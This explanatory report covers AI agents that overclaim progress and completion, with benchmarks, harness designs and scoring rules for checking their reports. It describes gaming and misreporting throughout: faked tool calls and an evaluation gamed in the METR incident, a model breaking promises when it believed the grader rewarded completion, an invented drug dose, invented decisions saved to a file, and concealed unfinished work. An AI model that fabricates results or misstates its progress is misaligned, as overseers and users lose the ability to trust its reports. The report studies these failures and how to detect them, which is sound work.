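One explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader checks only the final message, it may score a confident but false claim of completion above an honest report of partial work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes about its grader. They took a model from the development of OpenAI's o3 and trained it on invented documents. One version of the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at all costs and company leaders who demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. When a copy of the model from late in its reinforcement learning believed that the grader favored completion, it broke an explicit promise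 far more often, reaching 87% of the time by the end of the experiment. This is strong evidence that a belief about rewards can make a model less honest. But the researchers implanted the belief, and breaking a promise differs from misreporting progress.

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways that training could produce overclaiming. The first is specification gaming, in which a model learns to score well on the grader's measure without achieving what the measure was for. This can happen when the grader cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing description of it. The second is goal misgeneralization. If every training task were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, a model that had learned to finish tasks would behave the same as one that had learned to report tasks as finished. The two would differ only when the work became long or tedious.

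Specification gaming calls for graders that check the work, whereas goal misgeneralization calls for training tasks in which claiming to have done the work does not always coincide with doing it.

Smyth and colleagues cite some direct evidence of gaming from METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A transcript is therefore reliable evidence only if the agent cannot alter it or plant false entries in it.

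Few of the failures that users report involve gaming, where an agent appears to succeed without meeting the user's real objective, for example by exploiting an evaluation procedure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of 6,623 agent failures, found gaming in 1.9% of them. The true share could be higher, because users don't report failures they haven't noticed.

The evidence for goal misgeneralization is less direct. Goal misgeneralization should produce more false claims as tasks become harder, and METR found that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. Specification gaming could also produce this pattern, because claiming success stays easy while the work gets harder. Advani's AppWorld results show the opposite trend, with false successes making up 88% of the failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

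Some false reports are honest errors in the sense that the agent had some basis for its claim. Of 339 false or unsupported claims that agents later admitted to, Yang and colleagues classified 56 as cases where the agent had treated a real but partial result as proof of something more. In one case, a plugin passed a test that used a simulated version of its host program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. In another, the agent saw that a service was healthy and reported that its fix was running in production, but the service was still running the old version.

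An agent can also make mistakes about material it has read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to check, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It seems to have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written.

When an agent opens one proof and claims to have read 240, the claim is hard to explain as an honest error. Honest error also doesn't fit the logs that Guo and colleagues describe, in which an agent searched for a drug dose, got "None" as the result, and then reported a specific dose.

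Transluce's judge classifies a false claim as a mistake if the agent misread real evidence, such as a test summary, and as fabrication if the agent had no evidence to misread, as when it reports a test result that appears nowhere in the transcript. In one session, an agent asked a user 16 questions with a broken tool that returned empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each question and saved the decisions in a file for later agents to follow. The judge classified this as fabrication without having to determine the agent's intent.

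Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the conversation in 48% of the real episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting.

### OpenAI's o3 and the models that followed

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that, during training, had rewarded attempts for looking successful. To correct this, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

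The remedy described in GPT-5's system card, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks, seems to have worked in some situations but not others. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5 to download a file that did not exist, it reported the failure every time. But it concealed the problem in 72.5% of runs when the download tool was missing, and in 62.5% when the reading tool was broken.

The later GPT-5.6 models misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. They made explicit false claims in 48% of incomplete runs, compared with 65% for the Claude models, but were much more likely to leave the unfinished work undisclosed. These results suggest that a model can learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it has left a feasible task unfinished. They do not prove that OpenAI's remedy failed, because nobody tested the same models without it.

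Developers now look for the problem themselves. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, as Smyth and colleagues note, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviors OpenAI found in coding work. In September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. It also explained how it would report such incidents in future. These disclosures confirm that recent models still have the problem, but six selected cases cannot show how common it is.

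## Reports made during the work and passed to later sessions

A false status report partway through a run can change the work that follows, whereas a false claim at the end misleads whoever receives the work. The harness may use the status report to decide whether the agent continues, and the next session may use it to find out what is finished. For example, if the agent in the database job wrongly records that a shared date function works, a later session may build 40 reports that use the function.

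*The Unreliable Progress Bar* surveyed 17 widely used frameworks for building agents and found that 13 normally stop a run on a signal from the model. The researchers picked the frameworks by hand, so the proportion may not apply to agent frameworks in general. They also read the source code of OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. When a model replies with text and no tool call, OpenHands records the run as "finished", although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

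### Four stage tags

To find out whether models can give such signals accurately, the researchers used tau2-bench, the simulated customer service conversations in which Advani studied false success. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act but has changed nothing yet |
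| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task is unfinished |
| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done |

To determine the true stage, a program replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and inspected the result. The task was complete if the benchmark's success conditions held. In 20 of the telecom tasks, the agent also had to transfer the customer to a human. The environment looks the same whether an agent is gathering information or about to act, so the program accepted either of the first two tags until the environment changed.

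Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four almost always left the tag out, while the other seven included it in at least 93% of their messages. The table shows how often some of those seven named the right stage. Claude Opus 5's figures cover 106 of the 114 tasks.

| Model | Right mid-task | Right after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
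| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |

The four OpenAI models were right more than 90% of the time before anything had changed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 became unreliable mid-task and recovered at the end, while the newest models were accurate mid-task but much less accurate at the end. Someone who tested only the reports on completed tasks would have rated GPT-4.1 well above GPT-6 Astra.

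The figures for GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra do not include the effect of a formatting error. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a structured data format, and GPT-5.6-sol did so in about a third of its replies. The researchers' original program could not read tags inside the JSON, so it gave GPT-6 Astra a score of zero at every stage. A harness that read replies the same way would have received no usable reports from GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model mid-task.

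### Most wrong reports were out of date

Five models tagged their stage least accurately in the middle of the task. Between 82% and 90% of their wrong mid-task tags gave a stage from before the first change, and the rest marked the task complete too early, so these models understated their progress far more often than they overstated it. The experiment does not show whether they had lost track of the task or were repeating an earlier tag.

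Understating progress can also do harm, because an overseer might cancel a run that is going well, or a harness might send the agent back to a step it has already taken. Repeating a step such as issuing a refund does more harm than repeating one such as writing a report, which only wastes money.

Asking for more reports during the same run may not help, because errors cluster within runs and several matching reports can repeat the same one. In 73 of the 109 GPT-4.1 runs with at least two mid-task checkpoints, every mid-task report was wrong. Accuracy also fell during the middle stage. Claude Sonnet 5 was right at 30.5% of checkpoints in the first fifth of that stage and 5.1% in the last fifth.

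After a task was complete, the newest models' wrong tags also named earlier stages. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion at the 18 checkpoints that followed a transfer to a human, or at 42 others where the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved. It was right at 65 of the remaining 75. The scoring program could detect that a fault was fixed, but the agent may have been waiting for the customer to confirm it, which is reasonable for a service agent. The researchers identified customers' confirmations by keyword search and do not conclude that caution caused the errors.

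### Scripted tests with StageIF

The researchers could not choose when a report would be due in natural conversations, so they built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. Each task has one checkpoint for each of the four stages and a fifth where the agent should call a tool without reporting. The researchers wrote the conversation leading up to each checkpoint themselves, so a model's mistake at one checkpoint could not affect the next.

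Once the meeting has moved, the model should send a message ending with the tag for unfinished work. It can fail by leaving out the tag, formatting it wrongly, naming the wrong stage, or notifying the participants before it reports. StageIF counts these failures separately.

Here is how often three of the seven models in the main test reported correctly:

| Model | Waiting for information | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
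|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |

All of the seven models except GPT-5.5 did significantly worse on unfinished tasks than on finished ones, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Most failures were missing reports or tool calls made in place of reports, but in tau2-bench the models that usually reported failed mostly by naming the wrong stage. A harness can detect a missing report by itself, but it needs the environment state to detect a wrong one.

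Some of these failures would not harm the task. An agent that notifies the participants without stopping to report breaks the reporting rule but still does what the user asked. StageIF scores therefore measure whether a harness can rely on the reports, not how well the agent works.

### Reminders, hints and reasoning

The researchers tried several ways to improve the reports in StageIF. Telling the model the true stage barely helped, which suggests that ignorance of the stage was not the main problem. A reminder just before the reply raised correct reporting by at most 9.3 points. At the two checkpoints where models most often acted instead of reporting, the reminder reduced the share of responses with missing tags from 25.4% to 16.6%, but nearly half the responses were still tool calls. Turning on reasoning in four models changed accuracy on unfinished tasks by −12.5 to +7.5 points, compared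 with accuracy gaps of 52 to 88 points between unfinished and finished tasks.

The models could follow a reporting format in easier circumstances. When they had to add a marker only to their final reply, they did so correctly 99% of the time.

Asking directly recovered missing reports but did not correct wrong ones. When models had left out the tag, a separate request to classify the stage got the right answer 98% of the time, though the right answer was always NEEDS_INFO. In another set of conversations, where models had wrongly reported completion, the researchers asked about the stage again 820 times, and the models answered COMPLETED every time. An overseer who doubts a claim of completion should therefore check the work instead of asking the agent again.

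### Letting the report control the run

The researchers also compared ways of ending a run. Eight models attempted 12 two-step tasks six times under each rule:

| Rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| End the run if the agent reports completion or leaves out a required report | 40.8% |
| Return to the user when the agent replies without a tool call | 53.8% |
| Continue until the environment shows that both steps are done | 81.1% |

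Under the first rule, missing reports ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. Under the second rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent sent a message when it should have acted and the simulated user had nothing to add.

Factors other than the stopping rules also contributed to these differences. Only the first rule came with reporting instructions, which may have affected the agents' work. Results under the third rule depended heavily on the wording of the message that told the agent to continue. The successful version allowed the agent to use default values for missing information, as the user's messages did under the other rules. Without that permission, agents completed only 40.8% of tasks. The third rule also needs a program that can recognize finished work, as verifier gating does.

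### When a status report is worth having

A status report takes a few tokens and is available at any moment, while rerunning the full comparison in the database job might take an hour, and some tasks have no verifier. Some models' reports are also accurate at particular stages, and GPT-6 Astra reported the correct stage at all 726 of its mid-task checkpoints.

An overseer deciding whether to trust a tag needs to know how often the tag is correct when it appears. GPT-6 Astra reported completion at 65 of the 135 checkpoints where the task was complete, and at no more than one of the 956 where it was not. It therefore failed to report completion at more than half of the checkpoints where the task was complete, but at least 98% of its completion reports were correct.

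GPT-4.1's reports of completion were much weaker evidence, even though it correctly tagged 88.9% of completed checkpoints, which amounted to only 32 tags. It also made about 700 mid-task errors. If a tenth of its wrong tags claimed completion, which is the low end of the range for such models, then more than 60 of its completion claims were false and at most about a third were true.

These percentages come from short conversations and may not hold for long runs. Even a fairly unreliable report can help determine when to run a resource-intensive check, such as when the agent claims it has finished. The harness should also run checks at fixed intervals, in case the agent understates its progress or does not report.

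Better instructions may improve the reports too. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to have the model check each claim of progress against a tool result from the current session and say explicitly when something is unverified. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated invented status reports in its tests, including on tasks designed to elicit them, but gives no figures. Developers may also need to ask for updates. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the later model writes fewer of them during long runs, and its final message sometimes covers only the last step.

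### Progress files

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a job that spans many sessions to a software project staffed in shifts by engineers who know nothing about the previous shift. In its design, the first session sets up the project and lists the required features, all initially marked as failing. The list for one web application had more than 200 features. Each later session reads the list, a progress file and the history of code changes, then works on one feature and marks it as passing after testing it.

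The feature list addresses two problems Anthropic had observed. In some later sessions, agents saw that much of the application existed and declared the project finished. In others, they marked features as complete without testing them as a user would. Agents may change only the field that records whether a feature passes, so they should not delete or reword difficult features. Anthropic stores the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary notes.

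Marking every feature as failing at the start is a good safeguard against forgotten work, because untouched features still appear unfinished. However, the coding agent itself changes the mark, so "passing" is a self-report. It becomes independent evidence only if the harness runs the test and records the result.

A false entry can cause new errors in later sessions. Suppose that in the database job, the agent tests the new date function on three reports and writes "date function verified" in the file. In the next session, it rewrites 40 reports that use the function. When some of their totals come out wrong, it looks for faults in the reports, because the file lists the function as verified. It then adjusts several reports to compensate for the function's error, so repairing the function later will break them.

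The risk grows with the number of entries that new work depends on. If a share *q* of entries is false and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* entries is false is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If 5% of entries are false and the errors are independent, a report that depends on ten entries has a 40% chance of relying on at least one false entry. If the errors cluster, they would affect fewer reports, but each of those would probably depend on several false entries.

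An entry that understates progress can cause trouble too. If the file lists the payroll reports as not started, a new session may replace working versions with worse ones.

An agent starting a new session can catch some of these errors before building on them. In its 2025 prompting advice, Anthropic suggests having the agent read the progress notes, test list and code history, then run a basic test of the whole application before adding anything. The test would reveal an application that no longer starts, but probably not a wrong March total in one payroll report. The instruction to support claims with results from the current session is stricter. An entry from an earlier session has no such result, so the agent would have to repeat the check or report the entry as unverified.

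The same problem arises in compaction, when a harness condenses a long conversation, and in what Anthropic calls a reset, when a fresh agent starts from a handoff document. Either way, the agent continues from a model's account of its own progress. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that decisions about what to keep can be irreversible. If a summary keeps "40 reports complete" but drops the test output, the agent can no longer tell which reports passed a test and which it only assumed were correct.

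Anthropic suggests that these summaries cover what is complete, what is still open and how the agent handled any problems. Its suggested instruction doesn't include how the completed work was verified, but an overseer could add that requirement. The entry "payroll report 7 done" would then become "payroll report 7 passed the comparison for all 12 months at hour 9, using code version 31", which gives the next session a specific result to check.

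### Claims passed on by subagents

A main agent's progress report may also include unchecked claims from its subagents. In OverclaimBench, agents that had to delegate were less likely to disclose that a review was incomplete.

The warning in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 can relay such claims to users came from a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the card with internal discussions and records. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements had suggested the problem. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study such settings in future. The card confirms that the problem occurs but gives no rate. The problem may come up more with Opus 5 because the model delegates work more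 readily than earlier ones, according to Anthropic's prompting guide.

The instruction to compare claims with tool results may not prevent this, because in many harnesses a subagent's message reaches the main agent as a tool result. If a subagent writes that 20 reports pass, the main agent has a tool result from the current session that appears to support the claim, even if nobody ran the comparison.

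Delegation can also make an agent report completion while another system's part is unfinished. In one version of StageIF, the researchers removed the tool for the remaining step and said another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses across nine models, although the task was no closer to done. The models may have taken COMPLETED to mean nothing remained for them to do. To avoid that ambiguity, a harness can require the agent to report separately whether it has finished its own part and whether the whole task is done.

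A correction may not reach every place a claim has been used. The review of Opus 5 also mentioned internal measurements suggesting that the model made confident claims and later retracted them unusually often. If the main agent has already copied such a claim into a progress file or into instructions for ten subagents, retracting it in the conversation does not change either copy. To limit the damage, the harness can record a subagent's claim with the files the subagent produced and the command that tests them, and mark the claim as unverified until the main agent or the harness has run that command.

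## Partial credit, checkpoints and stalled runs

An overseer who doubts an agent's reports can count the units of work that pass a verifier. But many long tasks have only a single goal, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a program that maps floods. A pass-or-fail test of that goal returns "fail" until every fault is fixed, no matter how much of the work is done.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) shows how much information pass-or-fail scoring loses. The 17 models tested had 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks, which they carried out by typing commands. Only 50 of the 782 runs (6.4%) reached the pass mark of 95% of the available credit, and 241 earned less than 5%. The remaining 491 (62.8%) had done part of the work, but a pass-or-fail test would have grouped them with the 241 that had done almost none.

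### Subtasks and weights

Li and colleagues divided each task into subtasks with their own checks. At the end of a run, a program inspects the agent's files and outputs and gives each subtask a score between 0 and 1. The run's reward is the weighted average of these scores, like weighted progress except that a subtask can earn partial credit. Some checks are still all or nothing, such as whether a service responds. Others give a score that falls gradually as the agent's result gets further from the correct one, or that equals the share of a game's levels the agent has cleared. In the repair tasks, most of the weight goes to harder, hidden tests, so an agent that fixes only the visible cases earns little credit.

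The choice of weights can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent has 20 hours to reproduce an experiment in which a model classified medical images with 90% accuracy. The agent has trained a model with only 80% accuracy. The scoring rule gives no credit at 70% accuracy and full credit at 90%, so this subtask scores 0.5.

| Subtask | Score | Equal weights | Weights by expected hours | Weights favoring the final goal |
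|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the software | 1 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Prepare the images | 1 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Train a model | 1 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Match the published accuracy | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Repeat the result on new images | 0 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| **Progress** | | **70%** | **50%** | **40%** |

All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Weights based on expected hours are the most useful for forecasting when the agent will finish. Weights that favor the final goal come closer to measuring how much of the result the client has received.

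Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect on the score depends on how finely someone has divided the task. If installing the software counted as four subtasks instead of one, the agent's score would rise from 70% to 81% with no further work. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, treats the weights and the rules for partial credit as part of each benchmark's scientific specification. An overseer should report both with the score.

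### Requirements that partial credit cannot offset

In a weighted average, success on one subtask can make up for failure on another, but some failures should not be offset this way. If the agent reached 90% accuracy by training its model on the test images, it has not reproduced the experiment, even if it installed the software correctly.

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, handle this with two kinds of rule. Their benchmark has 100 programming tasks, each with a grader written by a practicing engineer. A gate is a condition that a run must meet to score anything, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. A blocker is an essential requirement that limits the score if the agent fails it. With *w*ᵢ as each criterion's share of the total weight, *c*ᵢ as its score and κ as the limit, a run scores:

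- 0, if it fails any gate;
- the smaller of Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ and κ, if it passes the gates but fails a blocker;
- Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, otherwise.

If matching the published accuracy were a blocker with a limit of 30%, the agent in the example would score 30% under all three sets of weights. If it had also broken a gate by training on the test images, it would score zero.

Blockers lowered the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs (7.8%), and gates set another 80 (2.3%) to zero. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, lost the most (3.7 points) because its runs had more credit to lose.

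*KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, is stricter. An agent that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, and one that meets them all starts at 0.40 and earns the rest from optional criteria. The argument is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm, no matter how well it is written. *Anchor* (2026) uses gates because an agent that changed nothing would otherwise earn credit on some tasks by passing several checks. Ma and colleagues avoided the same problem by counting only checks that fail at the start.

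Gates need more care while a run is in progress. If a gate requires all the project's existing tests to pass, an agent in the middle of a sound rewrite might score zero for an hour and 80% soon afterwards. An overseer should therefore see the weighted average and the list of failed gates separately. A gate against a forbidden action, such as training on the test images, should still raise an alarm immediately.

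### Scoring a run every half hour

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) expanded the benchmark to 77 tasks and gave agents three hours for each. Every 30 minutes, the harness ran the verifier in isolation from the agent. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and must write one that behaves the same way on hidden cases. It earns partial credit over six successive stages.

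The team compared checkpoint scores for 693 runs. The average reward rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end, and 60 runs crossed the pass mark only after the first checkpoint. Most of the improvement came from the 267 runs that gained more than 0.05 after the first checkpoint, while the other 426 stayed roughly level or fell. After the first hour, 181 runs still gained more than 0.05, and 38 of the eventual passes came in that period.

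Across the whole benchmark, half the successful runs took more than 57 minutes. A one-hour limit would have moved Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. That model needed few steps to solve a task, but each step took more than two minutes, so a late success may be due more to slow responses than to a long search for the answer.

The later hours were also the most expensive, because each call carried more context from earlier steps. The third hour accounted for 51% of estimated spending but only 21% of the tasks solved. Each success in that hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first. The true gap is probably smaller, because the estimate ignores the discounts that providers give for repeated text.

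The checkpoints gave information about progress that the agents' activity and claims could not. Among the 800 runs that failed after using the full three hours, simple statistics on the agents' commands did not reliably indicate which runs had made more progress. The harness tested every claim of completion and sent the agent back to work if the claim was false. Of these claims, 92% came in runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes and averaged 24 claims per failed run. Since a false claim didn't end the run, some agents may have been using claims to get their work tested.

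Anyone recording checkpoints must also choose whether to record the current score or the best so far. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing AI research, uses the best score so far to measure early, middle and late progress, then compares the final score with the best to measure how much of that progress the agent kept. In tests reported in *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026), a grader that only added up past milestones detected none of 14 cases in which an agent had reversed its work.

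### Where tasks stall

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, used partial scores to study how far agents get before they fail. Their 20 programming tasks take experts more than 1,000 minutes on average. They tested nine pairings of model and agent program, with three runs per task. The table shows how much of the required work was complete at the end of the runs, for one model from each agent program:

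| Work complete | Runs by GPT-5.3-Codex | Runs by Claude Opus 4.6 | Runs by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 41.7% | 38.3% | 65.0% |
| 30% to under 60% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| 60% to under 80% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% to under 100% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| All of it | 18.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, most tasks fall below 30%. Runs below 30% were the largest group for all nine pairings, but they made up more than half the runs for only four.

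Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern to tasks whose steps depend on one another, so an early failure blocks everything after it. They read the records of 50 failed runs and found agents repeating the same failing command with superficial changes, or editing code when the fault was in the computer's setup. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an outline of the solution without code, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%. Letting it retry with feedback from the tests instead raised the rate to 55.0%, but took nearly three times as long as working from the outline.

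An agent with a final score below 30% may still have made progress late into the run. For example, it could write most of a program and still fail nearly every test because the program won't start. Researchers need scores from during the run to learn when it stalled and whether it might have recovered.

### What a stall predicts

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had such scores for two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and the team analyzed 665 runs by seven models. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a budget of 20 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. Of the 1,517 public FrontierSWE runs, 724 had a complete record of intermediate grades.

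The researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task after the same amount of time, so differences in task difficulty or model ability could not explain the results. They measured a stall as the time since the run's last new best score. They also measured headroom, or how far the run's best score is below a reference level for the task, such as a score other runs have reached.

The longer a run had stalled, the less likely it was to improve soon. Each doubling of the stall's length multiplied the odds of a new best score in the next 2.5% of the budget by 0.92 on AutoLab and 0.74 on FrontierSWE, though the AutoLab effect was small enough to be chance. The length of a stall did not predict the size of the next improvement, but the room a run had left to improve did. On a 100-point scale, when one run scored 10 points lower than another, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger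 on AutoLab and 8.7 on FrontierSWE.

A rule that ended stalled runs would have treated two AutoLab runs the same, because neither had improved for about a tenth of the budget. The run with 65 points went on to gain another 22.7, while the one with 91 gained only 1.0.

### Why agents stop after submitting work

Agents ended 66% of the AutoLab runs themselves, typically after using a third of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the deadline, but the records don't include the reason.

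In both benchmarks, a run was most likely to end just after a graded submission. On AutoLab, only 26% of the last submissions before an agent stopped were new bests, compared with 47% of the earlier submissions in the same runs. The current score did not predict stopping either. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents stop because they have submitted something, not because the run has stopped improving.

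The agents' final messages on AutoLab fit this explanation, as 87% claimed that the work was complete and only 3% mentioned the time. About 11% of the stops do not look like decisions to end the run. In those runs, the agent announced a next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there.

Agents that stopped early could usually have scored higher if they had continued. The researchers compared runs that had stopped with runs of the same model that had similar scores at that point but were still working. By the deadline, the runs that were still working had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

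### Continue, restart or end the run

Zheng and colleagues used the recorded grades to calculate what different harness rules would have achieved. The simplest rule was to start a fresh run in the remaining time whenever a run ended early, and to keep the best result from any attempt. This would have raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The restarts would have added working time equal to 26% and 20% of a task's budget, respectively.

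Scores fell when the harness also restarted stalled runs, meaning any that had gone a fifth of the budget without improving. They were 4.6 points lower on AutoLab and 11.5 lower on FrontierSWE than when it restarted only runs that ended early. A restart discards the work in progress, and some of the stalled runs had the most left to gain.

A better rule weighs the expected gain from more work against its cost. Let *x* be the length of the stall, *g* the headroom, π(*x*) the chance of an improvement in the next step and μ(*g*) its expected size. Continuing for another step is worthwhile if

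π(*x*) · μ(*g*) > *c*

where *c* is the cost of the step, measured in points. Suppose one run has stalled for three hours and has a 5% chance of improving in the next half hour, but an improvement would probably add 30 points. Its expected gain is 1.5 points. Another improved ten minutes ago and has a 20% chance of doing so again, but has only about 2 points to gain, so its expected gain is 0.4. If half an hour of work costs the equivalent of one point, the overseer should continue the stalled run and end the other.

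The researchers built a controller that estimated a run's headroom from other models' final scores on the same task, looked up how much runs with similar headroom usually gained, and ended the run when the expected gain was too low. With average working time held to half a task's budget, it beat the best of the simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. The controller gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points when it used the length of the stall instead of headroom.

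These results suggest treating an agent that has quit differently from one that has stalled. If an agent quits with budget left and its work still fails the verifier, a fresh run is usually worthwhile. If the agent is still working, a stall alone is not a good reason to restart it. The overseer should end the run when its score is close to what comparable runs achieve, or when the likely gain no longer justifies the cost.

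The evidence is limited because the researchers replayed old runs and did not test the rules on live agents. They also could not compare a restart with telling the same agent to continue, as verifier gating does, because neither benchmark recorded what happens after that instruction. Keeping the best submission was essential, since returning the last attempt's final state scored about 8 points below a single run. A restart on a live database would need a clean copy to begin from, because the agent's earlier changes may be hard to reverse.

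A company doing a job for the first time has no other runs to compare with. When the controller measured headroom against the maximum possible score instead, its advantage fell to 2.4 points on AutoLab and 0.6 on FrontierSWE. The FrontierSWE advantage could be due to chance.

### The hard remainder

All these rules are designed to raise the score, but a higher score doesn't mean the task is finished. The main weakness of partial credit is that an agent can earn most of it on the easy parts of a task without being able to do the part that decides success.

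*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives a clear example. Its 108 tasks involve ordinary computer work, such as filing an expense claim, and average about 27 checkpoints each. With several actions allowed per step, three models scored as follows:

| Model | Average partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |

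GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 completed 40% more tasks. Completion fell sharply as tasks got longer. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, but none of the models in that analysis completed one.

The same gap appears in other benchmarks. On the 30 tasks with a six-stage ladder in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, runs earned 65% of the credit on average, but the pass-or-fail average was only 22%. Li and colleagues interpret the difference as useful progress that pass-or-fail grading discards. They may be right, but the scores alone can't show whether completing the last third of the ladder would take another hour of work or an ability the model lacks.

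Zheng and colleagues found some direct evidence that being closer to a target does not mean reaching it sooner. Among runs still below the median final score of other models on the task, a run 10 points closer to that median was not detectably more likely to reach it within the next tenth of the budget.

An overseer should therefore check which subtasks have never passed, as well as the total score. In the medical imaging example, it is useful to know that the model has never exceeded 80% accuracy and that the agent has not yet tried the new images. "70% complete" leaves out both facts and makes it sound as if the run just needs a few more hours. If the accuracy has been stuck at 80% since the fourth hour, the overseer may want a person to look at that subtask before paying for the rest of the run.

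## Finished work that is later undone

A high partial score can hide a subtask that has never passed, or one that passed hours ago and has since broken. Software engineers call the second case a regression. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a code change that makes a previously passing test fail. The idea extends to any acceptance criterion, so a unit of work has regressed if the verifier accepted it earlier in the run and would reject it now.

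In the database job, 13 reports had regressed by hour 30. That is the difference between gross progress (89 reports) and net progress (76).

### Measures that can only rise

Some common measures of progress cannot show a regression. If an agent ticks "payroll report 7" off a list and a later edit breaks the report, the tick remains. The best score so far does not fall when later work makes the result worse, and neither does the total from a grader that only adds up milestones, like the one in the PartHackBench tests.

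SWE-CI, a benchmark in which agents maintain a program over many rounds of changes, uses a score that can fall below zero. If *n* is the number of tests that pass now, *n*₀ the number that passed at the start and *n*\* the number that the finished program should pass, the score is

- (*n* − *n*₀) / (*n*\* − *n*₀), if at least as many tests pass as at the start;
- (*n* − *n*₀) / *n*₀, if fewer do.

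Suppose 50 tests pass at the start and the target is 80. An agent that reaches 65 scores 0.5. If it then breaks 25 of them, 40 pass and its score falls to −0.2.

Even a score like this can miss regressions, because it depends only on the total. If the agent in the database job finishes 13 reports in the same hour that it breaks 13 others, the count stays the same. To find regressions, an overseer has to compare each unit's results with its earlier ones.

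### The agent that logged itself out

A solo developer found a very short example while testing agents that operate a web browser. The task was to log in to a practice website, and it counted as done if the page showed a "Logout" link after the agent stopped. The developer set this condition before the runs and did not show it to the agent. The harness checked the page itself instead of relying on the agent's claim.

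This is what happened in one run by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta:

| Step | Action | Agent's reason | Logged in afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
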